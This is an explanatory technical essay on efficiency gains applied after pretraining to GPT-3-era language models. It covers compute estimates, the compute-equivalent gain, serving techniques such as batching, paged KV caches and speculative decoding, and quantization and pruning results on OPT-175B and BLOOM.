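# Efficiency gains outside pretraining, and how far they were applied to GPT-3-era language models

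## What counts as an efficiency gain outside pretraining, and which models are meant?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model, a long run in which it learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection. The resulting model is called a base model. Inference is running a trained model to produce output.

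Engineers can make a language model cheaper to run or more capable after pretraining. They can store its weights in fewer bits, train a smaller model to imitate it, prompt it more skilfully, connect it to a search engine, or train it further on instructions, human preferences or problems with checkable answers. Researchers who estimate how fast AI software improves have mostly measured pretraining. According to a review of these estimates in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, none fully captures improvements in post-training, meaning any further training of a base model. The size of that omission depends on what one counts as a gain and which model one starts from. GPT-3 and its contemporaries of 2020 to 2022 are a convenient starting point because they were released as base models and most of the techniques arrived while they were in use or later.

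### GPT-3 and its arithmetic

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and processed about 300 billion tokens in pretraining. Its context, the most text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words for prompt and answer together. It is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter to compute every token.

Two rules of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) convert those figures into amounts of computation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass through the network to work out how each weight should change. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open model for writing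 code, explains that this pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token in total.

For GPT-3 that gives:

- training: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP
- inference: 2 × 175 billion = 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

The training figure agrees with *EfficientLLM* (2025), a benchmark study of efficiency techniques, which puts GPT-3's training compute at about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so this total is also just over 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing training compute by inference compute per token shows that pretraining took as much arithmetic as generating 900 billion tokens.

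The rules leave out some compute, including part of attention, in which each token draws on earlier ones. This part grows as the context fills up. Kaplan and colleagues give it as 2 × layers × context length × width. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so a full context adds about 4.8 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, or 1.4%, which is small enough to ignore. The term would equal the 2N term only at a context of about 147,000 tokens. Models with contexts that long are now common, and the shortcut fails for them.

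A larger omission is that a FLOP count doesn't measure time or money. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and the hardware has to read all of it from memory for each new token, though one read can serve many users if the operator groups their requests. For a single user, this reading usually limits the speed, and the arithmetic units sit partly idle. Halving the bytes per weight can therefore make generation much faster without changing the number of multiplications, so the gain wouldn't appear in a FLOP count.

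### Three quantities that share a name

"Efficiency" in this literature refers to at least three different things.

The estimates of algorithmic progress concern the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In the Epoch AI post this appears as a line of capability against training compute: better algorithms or data shift the line to the left, so that less compute buys the same capability. People who run models for customers usually mean the cost per generated token, in money, time or energy. Users, in the end, pay for a solved task. That cost is the number of tokens an attempt consumes, times the cost of a token, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. (The division assumes that somebody can tell a success from a failure, which is often the hard part.)

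A technique can improve one of these and make another worse. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques of this kind, including verification. OpenAI researchers had a small GPT-3 model write 100 candidate solutions to a school maths problem. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned as a verifier, rated each candidate, and the system submitted the highest-rated one. With verification, the small model beat the 175-billion-parameter model, which was fine-tuned on the same problems but answered only once, and which had taken about 26 times as much compute to pretrain.

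Measured by training compute, verification is a gain of more than 26-fold. It doesn't change the computation per token, but it multiplies the computation per answer by about 200, since the system has to write 100 candidates and then read them all. The small model needs one twenty-sixth of the large model's arithmetic per token, so verification takes 200/26, or nearly eight, times as much computation per answer as asking the large model directly. The two methods are close enough in accuracy that the computation per solved problem rises by a similar factor.

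Which system is cheaper overall depends on how often people use it. *MELABenchv1* (2025), a comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models on Maltese text, has a compact expression for this:

efficiency = performance / (training cost + inference cost × number of uses)

In the verification case, the small model saves about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of pretraining but uses about 2.3 × 10¹² extra FLOP for each token of the submitted answer. The extra compute cancels the saving after roughly 130 billion answer tokens, or about 650 million maths problems at 200 tokens a solution. A company with a popular product might reach that number, but a research group that wants to show a capability once will never get near it.

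### The compute-equivalent gain

Techniques improve scores on different tests, and a ten-point gain on one test may not be equivalent to a ten-point gain on another. Davidson and colleagues convert these gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. Their procedure has four steps.

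1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the technique would reach p*.
4. The CEG is C′/C.

In each case the model is supposed to be compute-optimal, meaning that no other split between parameters and tokens would have done better for the same compute C.

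Take an invented benchmark on which a base model scores 30% after 10²² FLOP of training and 50% after 10²³. On a chart with the logarithm of compute along the bottom, the line rises 20 points for every tenfold increase. Now suppose a better prompt lifts the smaller model from 30% to 44%. The line reaches 44% at 14/20 of the way from 10²² to 10²³ on the logarithmic scale, which is 10²²·⁷, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The CEG is 5. In general, for a straight line,

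CEG = 10^(points gained / points per tenfold increase in compute)

The CEG is sensitive to the slope because the slope is in the exponent. If the same line rose only 5 points per tenfold increase, the same 14-point improvement would give a CEG of about 630, even though the prompt would be no better, because the benchmark would respond less to pretraining. Davidson and colleagues warn about this. Their straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark, and they call some of the estimates in that set implausibly high. The CEG has no meaning when no amount of pretraining would produce the behaviour. For example, a bare model cannot browse the web, however large it is.

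In most cases they had too few data points to fit a line, so they looked for a smaller model that, with the technique, outperformed a larger model without it. They took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. The figure of 26 for verification is one of these lower bounds.

CEGs measured on GPT-3-era models should be discounted somewhat, if only because the largest models were trained on too little data. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, which was far too few for the largest. A large model trained this way scores lower than it could have with the same compute, so the baseline rises too slowly as compute increases, and the CEG comes out too high. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Google's PaLM models. When they repeated one of their estimates on a model family they expected to be better trained, the gains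 shrank considerably.

One could also define the gain as the factor by which the technique lets a developer reduce compute while keeping the score constant. The two definitions agree only if the lines with and without the technique are parallel. If a technique helps large models more than small ones, its gain depends on scale, and a CEG measured at 6 billion parameters does not apply at 175 billion.

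The CEG also doesn't account for the resources a technique requires. Davidson and colleagues therefore also report the one-time compute for any fine-tuning, as a fraction of pretraining compute, and the factor by which inference compute increases. Neither figure includes human labour. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, likewise notes that its comparisons of training compute exclude the cost of collecting human labels. That cost can be most of the total expense. For one refinement of verification, people checked 800,000 reasoning steps, which would have taken more than 1,100 hours at five seconds a step. The fine-tuning took about 0.001% of pretraining compute.

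### The classes of technique

Techniques that work on a finished model fall into five classes. The last column shows what each one mainly improves and what it tends to make worse.

| Class | What engineers do | Do the weights change? | Main effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving and compression | Keep the attention keys and values of earlier tokens (the KV cache); group users' requests; store numbers in fewer bits (quantization); remove weights (pruning) | Not for serving; yes for quantized or pruned weights, with the aim of keeping the answers the same | Lower cost per token; compression may lose some accuracy |
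| Distillation and conversion | Train a usually smaller model on a larger one's outputs; replace parts of a finished model with cheaper ones and retrain briefly | Yes, and the result is often a new model | Lower cost per token; less training compute for the student |
| Prompts, sampling and tools | Show solved examples; ask for intermediate steps; draw many answers and choose one; connect a calculator or search engine; run the model inside a scaffold, a program that splits a task into steps and calls the model repeatedly | Usually not, though some tool use needs a short fine-tuning run | Less training compute for a capability; often many more tokens per task |
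| Fine-tuning on instructions and preferences | Train on requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning); then train towards answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) | Yes | Less training compute for a capability, above all for following requests |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Let the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the attempts that pass (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR) | Yes | Less training compute for a capability; answers often grow longer |

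Other papers group these techniques differently. Davidson and colleagues divide what they call post-training enhancements into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choice among solutions, and data for fine-tuning. Their term includes prompts and scaffolds, which involve no training, but excludes serving and quantization, because those aim to make a model cheaper to run while keeping its performance. *EfficientLLM* has three headings, which cover architecture choices in pretraining, fine-tuning, and inference techniques. Its subject is the cost of running and adapting models, and it has no heading for prompting.

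Writers also disagree about whether the last two rows of the table belong under "efficiency". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay sceptical of claims of exponential gains in training efficiency, puts RLHF and RLVR among changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". A commenter on the essay, in the discussion under *the nature of llm algorithmic progress*, disagreed, arguing that both methods, like instruction tuning, have raised benchmark scores well above what prompting a base model achieves, and that this improvement can be expressed as a saving. The commenter seems right wherever more pretraining would also have raised the score, since the CEG then has a value. The essay's position holds for behaviour that a base model would not show at any size. The same method can count as an efficiency gain on one benchmark but not on another, so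 it makes sense to settle the question separately for each benchmark.

### Borderline cases

Training counts as outside pretraining if it starts from a finished base model, and anything that goes into the original long run counts as part of pretraining. Most techniques are easy to classify under this rule, but two are not.

Synthetic data is text written by a model. If developers fine-tune an existing model on such text, the gain counts as post-training, and as distillation if the text comes from a stronger model. If they mix it into a new model's pretraining data, the gain counts as pretraining, even though the new model is in effect learning from an older one. The Epoch AI post treats synthetic data and distillation together as ways of reaching a capability with much less training compute. It cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, which kept 97% of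 BERT's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. That 3% covers only DistilBERT's own training run and excludes the compute used to train BERT, the teacher model. Estimates can differ by a factor of thirty depending on whether they count a share of the teacher's compute.

The other awkward case is training on selected data late in pretraining. Many developers now end pretraining with carefully chosen text, heavy in mathematics, code or worked problems. Within the original run, this counts as pretraining. Doing the same to a finished model from 2022 counts as post-training, although the model is still only predicting the next token. Google set the precedent with Minerva, which it made by training the finished PaLM model further on 118 gigabytes of cleaned scientific text, using about a tenth of PaLM's pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues count this as a post-training enhancement,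 and the rule above gives the same result, although the extra training took more compute than that term suggests.

### The models

A GPT-3-era model is a dense language model from 2020 to 2022 that followed GPT-3's recipe and was trained on few tokens for its size by later standards. The table below lists the main ones, with compute estimated by the 6N rule.

| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | Weights public? |
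|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Gopher | DeepMind, 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | No |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| OPT-175B | Meta, 2022 | 175 billion | about 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | To researchers, on request |
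| BLOOM | BigScience, 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Yes |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI, 2021 | 6 billion | 402 billion | 67 | 1.4 × 10²² | Yes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, 2022 | 20 billion | 472 billion | 24 | 5.7 × 10²² | Yes |
| Pythia (largest) | EleutherAI, 2023 | 12 billion | 300 billion | 25 | 2.2 × 10²² | Yes |

Pythia is a little late for the period, but it belongs on the list because EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built it for other people to experiment on. It is a set of models of many sizes, trained in much the same way.

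The tokens-per-parameter column shows that GPT-3-era models fall into two groups. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put the compute-optimal ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. All the models in the table with more than 100 billion parameters have about a tenth of that. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the largest Pythia are above the optimum, and look undertrained only in comparison with more recent small models, whose developers go far past it to reduce the compute needed for inference. So a researcher who tests a technique on GPT-J instead of GPT-3 changes the ratio of training tokens to parameters as well as the model's size.

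### What "applied" means

To say that someone applied a technique to "a GPT-3-level model" can mean any of three things, and they are not equally good evidence.

*Applied to GPT-3 itself* means applied to the 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI never published its weights, so only OpenAI could compress it or train it freely. Outsiders could send it prompts through a paid interface and, from late 2021, submit data for fine-tuning. OpenAI's own work on the model includes InstructGPT, which follows instructions, and WebGPT, which uses a web browser. GPT-3 is also the name of a family of models with as few as 125 million parameters. Results on the smaller models, such as the verification result above, don't count as results on GPT-3 itself.

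*Applied to an open model of like size* means, in practice, applied to OPT-175B or BLOOM. Both are dense and close to GPT-3 in parameters and training tokens, so compression should affect GPT-3's speed and memory use in almost the same way. Its effect on accuracy is less certain to carry over, because the training text differed. Gopher, PaLM and Jurassic-1 are as large or larger, but their developers did not release the weights, so nobody outside could repeat experiments that altered them.

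*Applied to a smaller contemporary* means applied to GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia or the smaller versions of OPT. Experiments on these models are inexpensive and plentiful, but their results require the most extrapolation to GPT-3. They can also understate how much a technique would have helped GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues note that asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator and other tools, struggled to learn to use them. A failure on a 6-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence that the technique would have failed on GPT-3.

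## How much cheaper can a GPT-3-sized model run while its answers stay nearly the same?

By the end of 2022, researchers had compressed OPT-175B, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, to fit on one GPU instead of five, and it generated text about three times as fast. In 2023 another group served several times as many requests on the same GPUs by reorganising the rest of the memory without changing the weights. The two gains overlap because both reduce the time spent reading memory.

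### Memory traffic sets the speed

For each token that GPT-3 generates, reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's A100, the usual data-centre GPU of the period, can read about 2 terabytes a second and perform about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 16 bits a weight, one A100 would need 175 milliseconds to read GPT-3's 350 GB of weights and 1.1 milliseconds to perform the 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. According to *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the model needs at least five 80-gigabyte A100s to run. Splitting it over more GPUs shortens both times by the same factor, so the ratio stays near 156 to 1.

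A GPU can process prompt tokens much more efficiently than it can generate new ones. The prompt's tokens are all available at the start, so the GPU can work on them together and load the weights once for all of them. Generated tokens have to come one at a time, because each depends on the one before. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, attribute most of the delay in a single request to generating tokens.

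The GPU also has to read the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. For GPT-3 the cache grows by

96 layers × 2 (one key, one value) × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 MB per token

The cache for a full context of 2,048 tokens therefore takes up about 9.7 GB. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) gives about 9 GB for OPT-175B, which is the same amount if a gigabyte is counted as 1,024³ bytes. The cache is worth the space because without it, the GPU would have to process the whole context again for every new token. With 1,000 tokens of context, that would take 1.1 seconds of arithmetic per token instead of 1.1 milliseconds.

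Batching spreads the reading of the weights over several requests. With b requests in the batch,

memory read per generated token = 350 GB / b + the cache of one request

The second term doesn't shrink, because each request has its own cache. On eight 80-gigabyte A100s, Kwon and colleagues had room beside OPT-175B's weights for about 60,100 tokens of cache, or 29 full contexts. At that batch size each token costs about 22 GB of reading, against 360 GB for a lone request, a 17-fold saving. If the average context is only 500 tokens long, 120 requests fit and the saving is about 67-fold. (These figures are arithmetic, not benchmarks, and they leave out everything except memory reads.)

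### Keeping the batch full

Early serving systems grouped requests into batches and ran each batch until its longest answer was finished. Suppose four users need answers of 20, 50, 100 and 400 tokens. The batch runs for 400 steps with room for one token per user at each step, or 1,600 tokens in total, but the users need only 570. New requests wait until the whole batch is finished.

Continuous batching updates the batch after every token. The scheduler removes finished requests, adds waiting ones, and runs the next step even if the requests differ in length. A new request therefore waits for one step instead of for a long answer to finish. Orca, a 2022 serving system that its developers tested on a GPT-3-sized model, works this way.

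Memory is still a problem because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so systems reserved enough cache for the longest possible one. At GPT-3's size, that means reserving 9.7 GB for a request that may use only half a gigabyte. Kwon and colleagues found that the systems they profiled filled only 20% to 38% of their cache memory with actual token data.

The vLLM system uses an idea from operating systems, which give programs memory in small pages. It divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens, assigns a request a new block when its last one fills up, and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. A request can then waste at most 15 token places, or about 71 MB at GPT-3's size. Looking up the blocks makes the attention step 20% to 26% slower, but the larger batches more than make up for it.

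Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on OPT models of 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters. With request lengths taken from real ChatGPT conversations, it sustained 2.7 to 8 times the request rate of an Orca-style system that reserves memory for the maximum length, at similar delay. It sustained 1.7 to 2.7 times the rate of an idealised version that was given the true answer lengths in advance. Orca's code wasn't available, so they wrote both versions themselves, and the comparison depends on how closely these match the original. vLLM also sustained up to 22 times the rate of FasterTransformer, an Nvidia engine to which they added simple request-level batching.

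The gain from paging was smaller on OPT-175B when requests were short. The eight GPUs had so much spare memory that even systems that wasted it could run large batches, so computation limited speed instead of memory. Paging helps most when contexts are long or memory is scarce.

It also lets requests share blocks, so when many prompts begin with the same text, the server can store that text's keys and values once. In a translation test on LLaMA-13B, a Meta model from 2023, vLLM's throughput was 1.67 times that of the idealised Orca when prompts began with one shared example, and 3.58 times when they began with five. GPT-3 users relied heavily on prompts with worked examples, so this would have suited them well. The savings are hard to estimate because OpenAI has published little about how it served the model, and it may already have been using some of these improvements.

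### FlashAttention and speculative decoding

When a GPU processes a prompt, each attention head compares every token with every earlier one and produces a square table of scores. At GPT-3's size, with 96 heads and 2,048 tokens, the tables for one layer take up about 800 MB. A simple implementation writes them to main memory, reads them back to turn the scores into proportions, and writes the proportions to memory again.

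FlashAttention, published in 2022, avoids these trips. It works through the table in tiles small enough for the GPU's fast on-chip memory. For each token it keeps the largest score so far, a running total for the normalisation, and a partial output. When a tile contains a larger score, the program rescales the total and the partial output to match. The result is the same as before, apart from rounding, and the full table is never written to main memory.

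*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions a threefold speed-up for certain training setups and less for others. The benefit for GPT-3 is probably at the low end, because its 2,048-token context is short and the tables of scores grow with the square of context length. There is almost nothing to save during generation, because each new token needs only one row of scores per head, about 0.4 MB per layer, while the GPU still has to read 100 MB of keys and values per layer.

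Speculative decoding speeds up generation because a large model can check several tokens in one pass about as quickly as it can write one. Most of the time in a pass is spent reading the model's weights.

1. A small draft model writes k tokens, drawing each from its own probabilities q.
2. The large model processes all k in one pass and computes its own probabilities p at each position.
3. Going from left to right, the program accepts a draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
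4. At the first rejection it draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p − q) and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts all k tokens, it draws one more from p.

The rule preserves the large model's output distribution exactly, so unlike most techniques that change how a token gets chosen, it doesn't reduce quality. Step 3 outputs a token x with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Step 4 adds max(0, p(x) − q(x)), so the total is always p(x).

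If the program accepts each draft token with probability α, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is

(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With four draft tokens, this gives 3.4 tokens per pass at α = 0.8 and 2.3 at α = 0.6. A draft model of 6.7 billion parameters needs about 4% as much compute per token as a 175-billion-parameter one, so four draft tokens add about 15% to each pass, and the net speed-up at α = 0.8 is about 2.9.

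The gain from checking draft tokens depends on idle arithmetic units. Almost all of them are idle when a server handles a single request, but on a busy server they are already processing other users' tokens. Checking four draft tokens means processing five positions per request, so arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights at a batch of about 31 requests instead of 156. If arithmetic is already the limit, the server processes five positions for every 3.4 tokens it produces, and throughput falls by about a third. Long contexts reduce this loss because the server reads each request's cache once for all five positions.

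*Quasar* (2026) combines speculation with compression by having the large model check drafts using 8-bit weights, which halves the weight data read in step 2. The exactness guarantee then applies to the 8-bit model's probabilities rather than the original model's, so any loss in quality from rounding the weights remains.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

GPT-3 would take up 175 GB at 8 bits per weight and 87.5 GB at 4 bits. The simplest way to store values in fewer bits is to divide the largest absolute value in a group by the number of available steps (127 on each side of zero for 8 bits), which gives the step size, and then round every value to a whole number of steps. At 8 bits, this works well for weights but badly for activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Engineers want activations in 8 bits too, because GPUs multiply 8-bit integers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

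The trouble comes from a few extreme activations. If most values lie between −1 and 1 and one of them is 100, the step size is 0.79, and nearly everything else rounds to one of three values. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, traced how such outliers develop. In small models they appear in some layers. At about 6.7 billion parameters they occur in every layer and at 75% of token positions, with around 150,000 of them in a sequence, yet all in the same six of the model's several thousand feature dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing as many random features raised it by about 0.1%. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.)

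Dettmers and colleagues therefore split each matrix multiplication in two. They kept dimensions that contain a value of 6 or more at 16 bits and multiplied the rest, over 99.9% of the values, at 8 bits. This nearly halved the memory for BLOOM-176B and kept its accuracy, but it did not speed up generation. With one request, a token took 239 milliseconds on eight A100s at 16 bits and 247 milliseconds on three A100s with LLM.int8(). The method does reduce the number of GPUs needed, though the fairer comparison is five to three, because the 16-bit model would have fitted on five.

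Xiao and colleagues found a way to use 8-bit arithmetic throughout. The outliers stay in the same channels for every token, so one can divide each activation channel by a fixed factor and multiply the matching weights by the same factor. The product does not change. Their factor for channel j is

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

where X_j are the channel's activations, W_j its weights, and α is usually 0.5. (It has nothing to do with the acceptance rate above.) If a channel's activations reach 100 and its weights reach 1, the factor is 10, and afterwards both reach 10. Neither is comfortable to round, but both are manageable. On OPT-175B, plain 8-bit rounding cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 66.9% to 35.5%, close to guessing on several of them. With SmoothQuant it was 66.8%. The gain in generation speed was modest, at 1.19 to 1.36 times on eight GPUs. For processing prompts, four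 GPUs did as well as eight had done before.

GPTQ leaves the activations at 16 bits and compresses only the weights, which account for most of the memory traffic when a server handles one request at a time. Ordinary rounding fails below 8 bits. Rounding OPT-175B's weights to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, worse than the uncompressed 13-billion-parameter OPT, and rounding them to 3 bits raised it to about 7,300.

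GPTQ reduces rounding error by adjusting later weights to compensate for the errors in earlier ones. Suppose two inputs are nearly always equal, each has a weight of 0.4, and weights must be whole numbers. Ordinary rounding turns both weights into 0, so the output drops from 0.8 times the input to 0. GPTQ would round the first weight to 0, add the lost 0.4 to the second, and round the resulting 0.8 to 1, which reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.2. In a real layer, GPTQ goes through the weight matrix column by column and spreads each rounding error over the remaining columns, in proportions that depend on how the inputs correlate. It looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², where X holds the layer's inputs for a sample of text. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of web text as the sample, and quantizing OPT-175B took 4.2 hours on one A100.

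At 3 bits, the model fits on a single A100 with a full context. Because the GPU reads the weights in compressed form and expands them on arrival, each token took less than a third as long as it had on five GPUs. On the cheaper A6000, the time per token fell from 589 milliseconds on eight GPUs to 130 on two. These times are consistent with the explanation of memory traffic above. At the A6000's bandwidth of about 0.77 terabytes a second, reading the weights alone would take about 456 milliseconds at 16 bits and 86 at 3 bits, if the GPUs work in turn.

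The cost saving is smaller than the 16- to 18-fold saving in GPU time per token obtained by multiplying the speedup by the reduction in GPU count. In the 16-bit setup, most of the GPUs are idle at any moment, and a competent operator would use them for other requests.

Rounding OPT-175B to 3 bits with GPTQ raises its perplexity from 8.34 to 8.68. The uncompressed OPT-66B scores 9.34, so the increase is about a third of the difference between the two uncompressed models. At 4 bits the increase is about 3% of that difference, which hardly anybody would notice. But perplexity and short multiple-choice tasks are narrow tests, and Frantar and colleagues themselves call for a study of effects on secondary measures such as bias.

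### Removing weights

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) applied the same error correction to pruning. It zeroes the weights whose removal is easiest to compensate for and adjusts the remaining ones. It removed half of OPT-175B's weights in about four hours without increasing perplexity on the main test set, and removing 60% increased it only slightly. Removing the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes, without correction, made the model unusable.

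Zeros scattered at random are hard to exploit for speed because GPUs are built to process regular blocks of numbers. Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, can skip zeros if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this more restrictive pattern raised perplexity by 0.39. Scattered zeros do save memory, although some of the saving is lost to recording their positions. Storing half the weights at 4 bits each, plus a one-bit marker for every position, takes 3 bits per original weight. OPT-175B compressed this way had a perplexity of 8.29, compared with 8.68 for plain 3-bit rounding.

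*Deja Vu* (2023) keeps every weight in the model but uses only some of them for each token, because many attention heads and neurons contribute almost nothing for any one input. Small predictors estimate which ones will matter, and the GPU reads only those. On OPT-175B, average accuracy stayed about the same until the system was skipping 75% of the model, and each token took less than half as long as with FasterTransformer.

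This would probably help less on GPT-3, for two reasons. First, OPT uses the ReLU activation function, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input, whereas GPT-3 uses a smoother function with few exact zeros. Second, the measurement was for one request at a time, and different requests need different neurons. If each needed a random quarter of them, a batch of eight would need about 90%. In practice the choices overlap more than random ones would, so less of the saving is lost, but the loss still grows with the batch.

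The table lists the results for GPT-3-sized models. The perplexity figures for SmoothQuant come from a different evaluation setup and aren't comparable with the others.

| Method | Model | Bits or sparsity | Quality before and after | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | BLOOM-176B | 8-bit weights and activations, outliers at 16 | Accuracy 68.2% → 68.0%, as Xiao and colleagues measured it | About unchanged, on 3 GPUs instead of 8 |
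| SmoothQuant | OPT-175B | 8-bit weights and activations | Accuracy 66.9% → 66.8%; perplexity 10.99 → 11.17 | 1.19 to 1.36 times faster generation on 8 GPUs |
| GPTQ | OPT-175B | 4-bit weights | Perplexity 8.34 → 8.37 | Timed at 3 bits only |
| GPTQ | OPT-175B | 3-bit weights | Perplexity 8.34 → 8.68 | 3.25 times faster (1 A100 instead of 5); 4.5 times (2 A6000s instead of 8) |
| GPTQ | BLOOM-176B | 4-bit and 3-bit weights | Perplexity 8.11 → 8.21 and 8.64 | Timed on OPT only |
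| SparseGPT | OPT-175B | 50% zeros, anywhere | Perplexity 8.35 → 8.21 | Main experiments cover accuracy only |
| SparseGPT | OPT-175B | 2 zeros in every 4 | Perplexity 8.35 → 8.74 | Main experiments cover accuracy only |
| Deja Vu | OPT-175B | Up to 75% skipped per token | No drop in average accuracy | Over 2 times faster than FasterTransformer, over 6 times faster than Hugging Face's library, at batch size 1 |

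### Do lightly trained models compress more easily?

A popular explanation for these good results is that GPT-3-era models were trained on few tokens for their size, so their weights hold little information and can tolerate heavy compression. Kumar and colleagues quantified this idea in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) by fitting a formula to several hundred small training runs. In the formula, the damage from rounding a finished model's weights grows with the number of training tokens and shrinks with the number of parameters. GPT-3, with 1.7 training tokens per parameter, should therefore be very easy to compress. But their largest models had under 2 billion parameters, so applying the formula to GPT-3 is a long extrapolation.

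The OPT results agree with the formula. Rounding to 3 bits with GPTQ raised the perplexity of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT by 4.0 and that of OPT-175B by only 0.34. Pruning also harms larger models less, and Frantar and Alistarh guess that the largest models have more parameters than they need. But Meta trained all the OPT sizes on about the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter, and these experiments can't separate the effect of size from that of lighter training. OPT-66B is an exception to the trend, since its perplexity rose by 4.8 at 3 bits, more than that of models a tenth of its size, apparently because many units in its early layers had become inactive during training.

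The claim looks wrong for activations. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) compared OPT-6.7B with newer models, including Llama, Mistral and the 35-billion-parameter Command-R, under plain 8-bit rounding of weights and activations. Only OPT, which had the largest outliers, performed worse after rounding. Xiao and colleagues also found milder outliers in LLaMA than in OPT or BLOOM.

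Even among older models, the loss from compression varies widely. Plain 8-bit rounding lowered BLOOM-176B's accuracy by four percentage points, but it reduced OPT-175B and GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model from 2022, to near-random answers. Light training cannot explain the gap between OPT and BLOOM, because BLOOM-176B saw more training tokens per parameter than OPT-175B and so should have been harder to compress. Other details of how each team built and trained its model must matter more.

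At 8 bits, SmoothQuant raises perplexity by about the same amount in old and new models. In the most comparable setting, the increase was 1.1% for OPT-175B, 0.7% for Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained on close to 300 tokens per parameter, and 1.2% for Llama-2-70B. So the claim that quantization does more harm to models trained on more data is plausible for weights at 4 bits and below but has little support at 8 bits. A proper test would need two models of GPT-3's size that differ only in how much they were trained, and no such pair is public.

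### Low-bit practice since 2023

The techniques of 2022 are still in use, mostly on other models. *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (2026) applies SmoothQuant to small models on ordinary processors. Engineers doing this still have to choose between fixing the activation step sizes in advance, which is faster, and computing them for each input, which can be more accurate. LLM.int8() is now less useful for saving time, and *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) notes that it can be slower than 16-bit inference.

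The main advance has been in rounding activations to 4 bits, where shifting outliers into the weights is no longer enough. QuaRot (2024) multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix and the weights by its inverse. Their product stays the same, but the rotation spreads each outlier over all the channels. In a layer with 10,000 channels, a single value of 100 can become 10,000 values of size 1, which are easy to round. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) describes HQQ, which needs no sample text and so avoids the risk of tuning the compressed model too closely to the sample. It also runs much faster than GPTQ, with similar results.

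For large services, *EfficientLLM* recommends 8-bit floating-point numbers as the default, on the grounds that the savings in memory and energy outweigh a small loss of quality. Because these numbers have an exponent, they cover a wider range than 8-bit integers and handle outliers better. Recent GPUs can also multiply them directly. Where hardware is scarce, the paper recommends 4-bit integers for the larger models. It bases this advice on tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For OPT-175B, 4-bit weights already caused almost no loss of quality in 2022, so the bigger change since then is that hardware and software have made low precision routine.

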